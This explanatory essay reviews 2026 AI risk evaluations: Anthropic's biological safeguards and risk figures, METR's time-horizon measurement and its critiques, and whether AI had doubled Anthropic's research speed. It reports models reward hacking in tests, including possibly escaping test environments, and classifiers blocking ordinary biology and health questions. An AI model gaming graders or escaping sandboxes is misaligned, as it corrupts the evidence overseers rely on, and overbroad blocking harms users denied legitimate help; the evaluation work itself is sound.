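Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reviewed the evidence behind the conclusion. Anthropic gave most weight to realistic biological tasks, uplift trials and comparisons with experts, and it cited the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42 times. It also argued that the models' poor strategic judgment limited what an attacker could get from a single conversation. Mowshowitz replied that an attacker might lack one specific piece of knowledge rather than a strategy, and a single conversation could then be enough.

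The risk report also gives a numerical estimate of the danger, which companies rarely publish. For novel weapons, Anthropic put the chance that a given well-resourced group would make a serious attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each group, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 500. Mowshowitz reports an overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

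The ends of this range differ by a factor of 400, but the high end matters much more to a decision. If both were equally likely to be right, the average would be about 1 in 100, since the low end adds almost nothing. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end may be too low, because large states might be more willing to try than Anthropic assumes and accidental releases have happened before. These figures are for the whole danger, but to decide on safeguards, a company also needs to know how much of that danger its model adds, which the uplift trials are supposed to measure.

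Tests for the higher threshold have not kept up with newer models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, found that Anthropic's newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. The reviewers urged Anthropic to develop new tests with outside groups, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Anthropic said it held its own September 2026 judgment "with some uncertainty", and it kept the biological safeguards from the previous model.

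### Whether the caution was worth its cost

Anthropic designed Opus 4's classifiers to block a narrow class of weapons-related help, and its tests suggested that they would add only a moderate amount of computation. The classifiers would wrongly block some legitimate users, but most users would never notice them. Because applying the safeguards unnecessarily would do so little harm, even a small chance that the model was over the threshold justified them.

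The laboratory trial doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4. Opus 4 was one of the models participants could use, and the results are compatible with both no uplift and a worrying amount. The trial also appeared nine months after the release. If Anthropic had waited for it, the company would have run Opus 4 under weaker safeguards for those nine months and still not had a clear answer. By then it would also have had newer models to assess.

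Acting early gave Anthropic time to develop the safeguards before it was confident it needed them. The Next Web reports that the classifiers didn't cover some contractors' traffic until April 2026. But Anthropic had working classifiers by the time it concluded that a model had probably crossed CB-1.

There is also evidence that some people seek this kind of help. *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks* (Combs, 2026) reports cases in which people used Anthropic's models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. They don't show how much the models helped.

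The burden was much greater with Claude Fable 5 in 2026. Anthropic released it with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* called the range of blocked questions "sometimes comically" broad. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a more precise classifier that sent about 85% fewer questions to the less capable model in testing, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Most of the original blocking was therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard.

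Anthropic had expected this, and says the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. That is a good defence of the launch, because a delay would have left people with biology questions no better off and kept the model from everyone else too. It is a weaker defence of the restrictions that remained after the August update, when Fable 5 still couldn't do professional biology research or drug development. Nobody has published an estimate of how much those restrictions delay treatments.

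The evidence for caution was also stronger by then. Anthropic's tests indicated that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some complex biological tasks and give an attacker significant uplift. It was reasonable to adopt the higher estimate for both Opus 4 and Fable 5, but doing so justified only some form of protection, not blocking questions about someone's blood test results.

The value of one company's caution also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose weights anyone can download. The model refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests across several categories, but anyone with the weights can train those refusals away. If such a model helped an attacker as much as a restricted one, the restrictions would prevent little harm and still burden researchers.

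Developers can reduce that burden by checking who their users are. Anthropic has started a programme that gives verified life science professionals access to some of its models with fewer restrictions on biology. Checks like these mean a false alarm does less harm, so the company can keep acting on the higher estimate for everyone else while the laboratory evidence remains uncertain.

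## Autonomy tests and the choice of tasks

The laboratory trial tested what people could do with a model's help. Some other dangers come from a model working alone for days or weeks, for example by automating AI research or sabotaging it. To argue that its model can't do this, a developer has to know how long a project the model can finish without human help. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

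METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced the time horizon. The measure caught on partly because people who have never seen the test can understand "two hours of skilled work" but not "71.5% on test A". But the same model's time horizon can double or halve when testers change the tasks, the scoring or the curve they fit to the results.

### How METR computes a horizon

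METR first times people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the models, and asks them to work as fast as they can. If several people complete a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For three engineers who took one, two and four hours, that is the cube root of 1 × 2 × 4, or two hours. (The ordinary average would be 2 hours 20 minutes.)

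The model then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is an S-shaped curve, to the model's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The formula can be written as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, and β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

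Suppose a model attempts three tasks ten times each:

| Human time | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 5 of 10 | 50% |
| 8 hours | 2 of 10 | 20% |

A curve with h = 2 hours and β = 1 passes through all three points, so the model has a 50% horizon of 2 hours and an 80% horizon of 30 minutes.

METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon therefore depended less on luck in each run than on which tasks of that length METR had included. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent, all of a model's attempts at a task should have had the same result about 60% of the time, but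 they did so 83% of the time. Extra runs of the same task therefore add less information than independent runs would.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are usually several times faster on tasks they complete. METR's human testers come to each task with little background, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. People often misread the result as meaning that the model can work for two hours, or that it can replace an experienced employee for that long.

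A company also can't hand over every task shorter than the horizon. METR (2026) warns that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. On the curve in the example, the model reaches 98% only on tasks that take a person about two and a half minutes. The two-hour figure would badly mislead a developer making a deployment claim for work that requires such high reliability.

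### Same models, new tasks

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73, removed 15 and revised 53 others, and it increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also switched to different software for running the tests. The estimates for some models changed considerably:

| Model | 50% horizon, old suite | 50% horizon, new suite | Change |
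|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (1106 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | +11% |

METR attributes most of this to the new tasks and to random variation, and only a small part to the software.

Because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, progress looked faster. Measured from the start of 2024, the doubling time for the leading models' horizons fell from 109 days to 89, which means horizons grow about seventeenfold in a year instead of about tenfold. Although no model had improved, anyone forecasting when models would reach a dangerous horizon would have had to choose an earlier date.

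METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which is natural when testers add tasks without rigid selection criteria. It considers the new suite better overall, which seems right. But the two suites can't confirm each other's results, because they share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs, according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

The long tasks matter most for a risk claim, but they have the weakest human data. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the others.

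The post *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about shorter tasks. In 2025, the leading models' horizons were between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could have raised its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reply was that the trend didn't rest on those few tasks, because it went back six years and other datasets showed similar exponential growth. This is a good defence of the trend, but it is less help to a developer writing a safety case, who needs to know the horizon of one particular model.

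### How long is Opus 4.6's horizon?

METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is so high because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours, which leaves little data on the task length at which the model's success rate drops.

In March 2026, a researcher at METR recalculated the horizon using other defensible methods:

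| Method | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in human times | 5 h 20 min |

Oddly, the extra successes in the second row lowered the model's 50% horizon. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitted curve has to be flatter. A flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

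Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, had a large effect because they include all five RE-Bench research tasks. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on three of these, which its predecessor had failed at least half the time. A model may have seen the answers to public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR's researcher suspects that the large effect mainly shows how much a few tasks can change the estimate. If so, excluding those tasks would discard real evidence of ability, and a risk claim shouldn't rely on the 7-hour figure.

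The adjustment for errors in human times has a better justification. The researcher estimated that 80% of individual human times were within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of METR's estimates were within a factor of four. When measurements are this noisy, the longest ones are probably too long, because overestimated times are more likely to end up among the longest. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest models. But the size of the correction is very uncertain, and the researcher couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

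METR had also made a mistake in its fitting procedure, where a penalty term made the curves too shallow. Removing the term in March lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon, but every estimate stayed inside the original interval. The researcher thought the choice of tasks created more uncertainty than any choice about how to analyse them.

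For a safety case, the interval is more useful than the central estimate. Suppose a developer regarded a 40-hour horizon, about a working week, as dangerous. With an estimate of 12 hours, the chance that the horizon exceeds 40 hours would be about 8% if the uncertainty above 12 hours is roughly log-normal. If a miss were nine times as bad as a false alarm, the highest acceptable chance would be 10%, so the risk claim would succeed, but it would fail if a miss were 100 times as bad. In May 2026, METR began warning readers that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the task suite it was using.

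### What outside statisticians found

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, published in October 2026, fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long were almost equally difficult for models. An increase in a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore reflects much less improvement than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

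This is a problem for safety margins measured in hours. A developer might say that its model's horizon is only a tenth of the dangerous length, but the gap in ability could be large or small. METR's data can't show which if the dangerous length exceeds the longest tasks in the suite. The paper warns that longer tasks might include another flat stretch. A modest improvement could then carry a model across it quickly.

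The paper doesn't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and neither does *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a November reanalysis that focused on the human times. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known, even when it comes from a single person or an estimate. When ErnestScribbler accounted for the uncertainty in these times, the intervals for the horizons widened by 14%.

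A systematic error had a much larger effect on the horizons. People work at very different speeds, and METR's testers might all have been unusually slow or unusually fast. An error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Yet no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

Both results make sense because the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If every human time is too long by a factor c, then every horizon is too long by the same factor:

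log(c × h) = log c + log h

The line moves up by log c, and its slope, which gives the doubling time, stays the same. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the error moves the date at which models reach a given horizon by just over four months. That hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, but for a developer deciding whether to release a model next week, it could change whether the model is above or below the threshold.

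ErnestScribbler identified one possible error that might affect the trend but couldn't be tested with the public data. If METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to those for easier tasks, which would make newer models' horizons too low relative to older models'.

Whether to count failed human attempts when estimating task length is also disputed. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. But someone who gives up after six hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than six hours. Including such attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%.

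Another post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, uses human failures to define a new measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR tested. If people complete 40% of eight-hour tasks and a model completes 45%, the model counts as better than human at eight hours, even though its 50% horizon is shorter than that. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Comparing models with people is reasonable, but if METR is right about why people failed, the measure understates human workers' reliability and makes models look closer to overtaking them.

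*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are roughly ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, and when the success rate is high, the hard ones lower the average more than the easy ones raise it. METR's own checks mostly raised the 80% horizon, and some alternative curves doubled it. A deployment claim needs a high success rate, so this disagreement matters more than the arguments about the 50% horizon to a company that wants to rely on a model.

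### When people check the work

METR's tasks have clear goals that a program can check, unlike much real work. METR has found that the models it tests perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. In its review of AI-written code changes, described earlier, software maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed an automatic grader.

If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at every task length, the example model's success rates would fall from 80%, 50% and 20% to 40%, 25% and 10%. The model would have no 50% horizon by the reviewers' standard, because producing acceptable work half the time would require passing the grader every time.

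Whether automatic scoring is too generous depends on the claim it is used to support. A maintainer might reject working code because it is hard to read or doesn't follow the project's conventions. A company that has to maintain the code for years cares about this, so for a deployment claim the rejection should count as a failure. Someone using a model to write a program that copies itself to other computers would care only whether the program worked, so the automatic grader's higher score is the better guide for a claim about that risk. AI research falls in between. Researchers can throw away messy code after an experiment, but a badly designed experiment can mislead them for months.

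Evidence from outside the suite is just as divided. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, cites agents that had written a web browser or a compiler, or moved a large game to a new platform. Such jobs would take people weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured horizons suggested. But the goals were unusually clear, since it is easy to check whether a compiler compiles a program correctly. The author doubted that agents would still be failing half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

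Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes the other side, using data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which relies on another index of AI capability. But a gap that large is hard to dismiss, and OpenAI itself reports that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original suite.

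Both sides may be right about the work they describe. An attacker who can state the goal precisely and check the result automatically may get weeks of work from a model whose time horizon on ordinary office tasks is under an hour. Before choosing a horizon, a developer therefore has to say whether the dangerous task is more like ordinary office work or like work with a precise goal and automatic checks.

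### Runs in which the model cheats

Sometimes a model passes a task without doing the work, for example by exploiting a mistake in the grading program. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then examine the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. When METR revised its task suite in January, the tasks it changed or removed included some that were easy to cheat on.

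The way testers score these runs can have a large effect. Suppose the example model also passed three of its ten runs on the eight-hour task by cheating, and the testers had counted those runs as failures. The table shows what happens to the fitted curve if they leave the runs out or count them as successes instead:

| Cheating runs count as | Success rate on the 8-hour task | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
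|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20% | 2 h | 30 min |
| Missing | 29% | 2 h 22 min | 26 min |
| Successes | 50% | About 5 h | 16 min |

Scoring three of the thirty runs more generously changes the 50% horizon by a factor of two and a half. It also lowers the 80% horizon, because the model then appears to do as well on eight-hour tasks as on two-hour ones, which flattens the curve. More generous scoring can therefore lower an estimate, so testers have to check its effect on the number they plan to use.

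For a deployment claim, cheating is a failure, because the customer hasn't received the work. For a risk claim, I think it is closer to a missing result, because a shortcut doesn't show whether the model could have done the task properly. Ideally, the testers should remove the shortcut and run the task again. If they can't, they should report the horizon under both scoring rules and base the risk claim on the higher one.

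Sometimes the shortcut is itself evidence of a dangerous ability. Guessing a poorly protected answer takes little skill, but a model that escapes the test environment through an unknown flaw has shown one of the skills that would make an autonomous model dangerous. Counting that run as a plain failure would lower the model's estimated horizon, even though the run gives testers more reason to worry.

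### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

By late 2026, the leading models were too capable for the January suite to measure well. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's replacement measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

The new suite includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week. It also reports that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days), compared with 89 days on the January suite. Since METR changed both the tasks and the models, the longer doubling time isn't good evidence that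 progress has slowed.

METR also added more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by checking huge numbers of answers automatically. They can't easily do this for decisions such as which research direction to pursue, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

The models did much worse on these tasks. In one, a model had to design a new test of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the design. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

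The models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. A small group of experts gave these ratings, which have no obvious equivalent in hours. METR researcher Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

Averaging both kinds of task into a single horizon would hide this difference. METR reported the two separately, so readers can consider which kind of ability a particular danger requires.

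### How METR turned test results into a statement about risk

In June 2026, METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper bound on the model's abilities quickly. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish a bound. It said it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

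METR nevertheless concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't take over and reliably complete a whole frontier research project lasting several weeks. Some evidence for this came from the tests, where the model occasionally misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, judged poorly which measures of success and which information mattered most. METR also relied on the trend from earlier models. METR's results were consistent with Mythos 5 being roughly on that trend, and a little extra information from Anthropic supported this.

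METR accepted the higher estimate of the model's ability on well-defined software tasks, then argued that fully automating research also requires judgement, at which the model was weaker. Its safety argument therefore didn't rest only on comparing a time horizon with a threshold. As with the three skills in OpenAI's cyber tests, this reasoning holds only if the danger requires both abilities and the model has to supply them itself.

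Human researchers could instead choose the experiments and leave the well-defined work to the model. METR's conclusion doesn't cover this arrangement, because it concerns only full and reliable automation. A developer who quoted it as evidence that Mythos 5 couldn't greatly speed up AI research would be claiming more than METR did.

For later models, METR's own tests were a smaller part of the evidence. When METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Relying on these other sources gave METR far more data than it could have collected in that time, but much of the data came from the model's developer. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary,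 although METR approved the final text.

In the next assessment, of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR believed that the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, though it said it was uncertain about the latter. METR had reached these views by September 23. When it published them in November, it referred readers to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on much more internal information and, as Newsroom America reports, suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

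METR didn't say what probability it meant by "unlikely". Even 5% would be too high for a risk claim if a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm. METR was uncertain because its software tasks no longer gave an upper bound and its judgement tasks were new, few and scored by hand, which makes a smaller number hard to defend. A developer can therefore reasonably use METR's conclusion to argue that a model won't replace its research staff, but needs other evidence to argue that the model won't speed them up.

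## Anthropic's threshold of doubled research speed

METR thought Claude Mythos 5.2 probably couldn't automate AI research, but this didn't settle how much the model was speeding up the people who do it. Anthropic has a threshold for this kind of speed-up. During 2026, an estimate based on the company's own figures came within 2% of that threshold, and Anthropic had to decide whether to say the speed-up had reached it.

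### What counts as doubling

Anthropic considers its threshold for automated research crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

An acceleration counts as dramatic if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities to improve at double the normal rate, and if automated research is plausibly responsible for much of the doubling. Faster progress from extra staff or computing power doesn't count. The new rate has to be double both the rate Anthropic would have expected and the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

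The two conditions require different amounts of evidence. AI only has to be a plausible cause of the doubling, so the policy favors the higher estimate on that condition. But Anthropic has to observe or expect the doubling itself, and a 30% chance of a doubling is too low to count as expecting one.

In Anthropic's example of a normal year, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together have the same effect as nine times as much computing power. At double the rate, two years of this progress would happen in one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

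Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because a researcher who works twice as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to run. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress, after readers pointed out that the original wording could mean either. In July it also excluded cases in which AI only offsets a slowdown elsewhere. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of a loop in which better AI speeds up the development of still better AI.

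### February: a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research "very low". The company's most capable model at the time was Claude Opus 4.6. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reasoned that if the model couldn't do that job, it was not close to automating research as a whole.

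METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems with the survey, including that the lowest probability staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 had thought there was a 40% chance, they would all have answered "unlikely". But if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 40% chance is far too high for a risk claim under the decision rule. METR recommended adding an option such as "below 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

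The wording of the survey may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey was one of its main inputs for ruling the capability in or out, and put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered this a minor issue, but thought it could have led people to understate what the model could do.

Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "unlikely". Anthropic messaged them directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more doubtful on reflection.

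That may well be true, but Anthropic didn't follow up with the 11 people who had answered "unlikely". If two of them had also misread the question and really thought the model could replace a junior researcher, nobody would have found out. Checking only the high answers can only lower the final count. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it saw only summaries of the conversations. METR also learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question, so the correct count was 15 "unlikely" answers and one missing.

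METR doubted that staff could judge this well in any case. Its earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's estimates of AI's effect on their own work.

Its most important objection was to the step from "cannot replace a researcher" to "low risk". Models could speed up AI progress enormously without replacing any researchers, by running the experiments, writing the code and analysing the results while people chose the overall direction.

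METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It had run its own tests, and by the time of the review the public had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

Public use was good evidence about Opus 4.6, but a developer can't use it to decide whether to release a model. It also provides little evidence about models that only the developer's staff can use.

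### August: just under the line

By August, Anthropic was using such a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's second *Risk Report* (2026) covered both models as of July 15.

The evidence that these models couldn't replace Anthropic's researchers was fairly good. 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports results from CoBench, a test based on Anthropic's real research. Model 2 succeeded on 62.8% of it, about 8 percentage points more than Claude Mythos Preview, while Anthropic's researchers succeeded on 85%. Anthropic concluded that its models had not replaced its researchers, especially the more senior ones.

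The evidence on acceleration was much less clear. In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests were saturated and it was seeing early signs of acceleration.

METR also read a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one early indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

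METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These conclusions are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

### What the higher reading would have required

In the cyber and biology cases, developers had several tests and could adopt the highest credible result. Here, even the figure of 1.97 was below the threshold. To adopt the higher reading, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed because the true rate could easily be above the estimate.

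The true rate could easily have been above 2. A company with an estimate of 1.97 would need a standard error of about 0.02 to claim with 90% confidence that the rate was below 2. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. METR's later estimate of the same kind of speed-up had a 95% interval 1.3 points wide.

Suppose a reviewer accepted Anthropic's view that the estimate was probably too high, and put the chance of a true doubling at only 30%. Under the decision rule, the reviewer could accept the claim that the threshold had not been reached only if a miss were less than about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

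A false alarm would have done Anthropic little harm, because much of what it had planned for this threshold was sensible anyway. It planned to keep logs of all critical AI development, check its models systematically for harmful goals, and complete ambitious security research projects that it had already launched by April. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't by itself have forced a pause, because the policy requires delays only in certain situations involving competitors. One example is when Anthropic can't yet make a strong argument that the risk is contained and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model.

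The main new duty would have been to commission an outside review, which Anthropic must do when it heavily redacts a report on a model over this threshold. The public version left out the passage about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2, and that omission alone may have been enough to trigger the duty. Anthropic would have had to send the report to a reviewer within a week of giving it to the board, and ask for public comments within 30 days.

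Even without that duty, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have asked for a review, but Mowshowitz noted in August that it hadn't. METR reviewed the section anyway, as part of a longer investigation, and published its findings on November 5. Under the higher reading, the public might have learned about the private estimate in September.

Missing a crossing was also less harmful than in the biology case, because crossing this threshold doesn't give anyone a weapon. Outsiders would lose time to respond, which could matter a great deal if AI progress is speeding itself up, since the models are helping to build their successors while the review is pending. Because a false alarm would have done so little harm, Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed, or at least written, as it had for Claude Opus 4 in biology, that it couldn't rule out a crossing.

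### What METR measured in November

METR's longer investigation ran from August 12 to October 29. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its assessments. Its staff studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, but didn't try out the unreleased models.

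The investigation produced several numbers, which measure different things:

| Number | What it measures |
|---|---|
| **1.9** (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | How fast Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown since October 2025, relative to their earlier growth |
| **1.1 to 2.9** | The same ratio under other ways of analysing the scores |
| **1.4** | The same ratio when METR includes models from all developers |
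| **About 2** (1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR) | METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence the public can't see |
| **About 80%** | METR's guess at how much of the current acceleration is due to AI |
| **About 12** | How many times faster Anthropic's staff think AI makes them at their own work |

The first number comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that a ratio of 1.9 implies the latest year brought roughly two years' worth of progress at the past pace. If the uncertainty above 1.9 is roughly log-normal, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. With errors of this size, Anthropic would need an estimate below about 1.55 to keep that chance under 10%, and below about 1.26 to keep it under 1%.

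The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Mythos and no lasting change in pace. An earlier estimate in an Anthropic system card was about 1.7. Adding the newer internal models raised it to 1.9 and made a lasting change look more likely. Outsiders who only see released models would therefore tend to get a lower estimate than Anthropic does.

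### Why other methods gave 1.1 or 2.9

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only errors in the models' scores. METR got the wider range by changing its assumptions, including how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks is distributed.

This assumption matters because difficulty has no natural unit. Suppose a model learns to solve 10 new tasks in one year and 20 harder ones in the next. If the tasks are evenly spaced in difficulty, the rate of progress has doubled. If the harder tasks are only half as far apart, the 20 tasks cover the same range of difficulty as the first 10, and progress hasn't sped up. Nobody can tell which spacing is right by counting solved tasks, and according to Brinsa, METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

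The data can't show which assumption is right, so a reviewer has to judge how plausible each one is and count how many of the plausible ones put the ratio above 2. Choosing 2.9 because it is the highest would be a mistake, just like relying on the highest of several noisy scores, and in a risk claim it would be worse to choose 1.1 because it is reassuring.

METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4, which it got by including other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, in which case part of the later growth is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case its own scores are the better guide to real progress.

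The first explanation would be evidence that the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic has to compare the new rate with its fastest earlier period of sustained progress, so if METR's baseline includes an unusually slow stretch, 1.9 is too high for this comparison. The policy also does not specify whether the pace of "AI progress" means Anthropic's progress or the whole industry's. If it means the industry's, 1.4 would be the more relevant number, and it is well short of a doubling.

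METR still judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Most of the team agreed, but not all. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may be smaller on complex real-world work. METR found the same gap between its software tasks and its judgement tasks when it measured time horizons.

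### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause. METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

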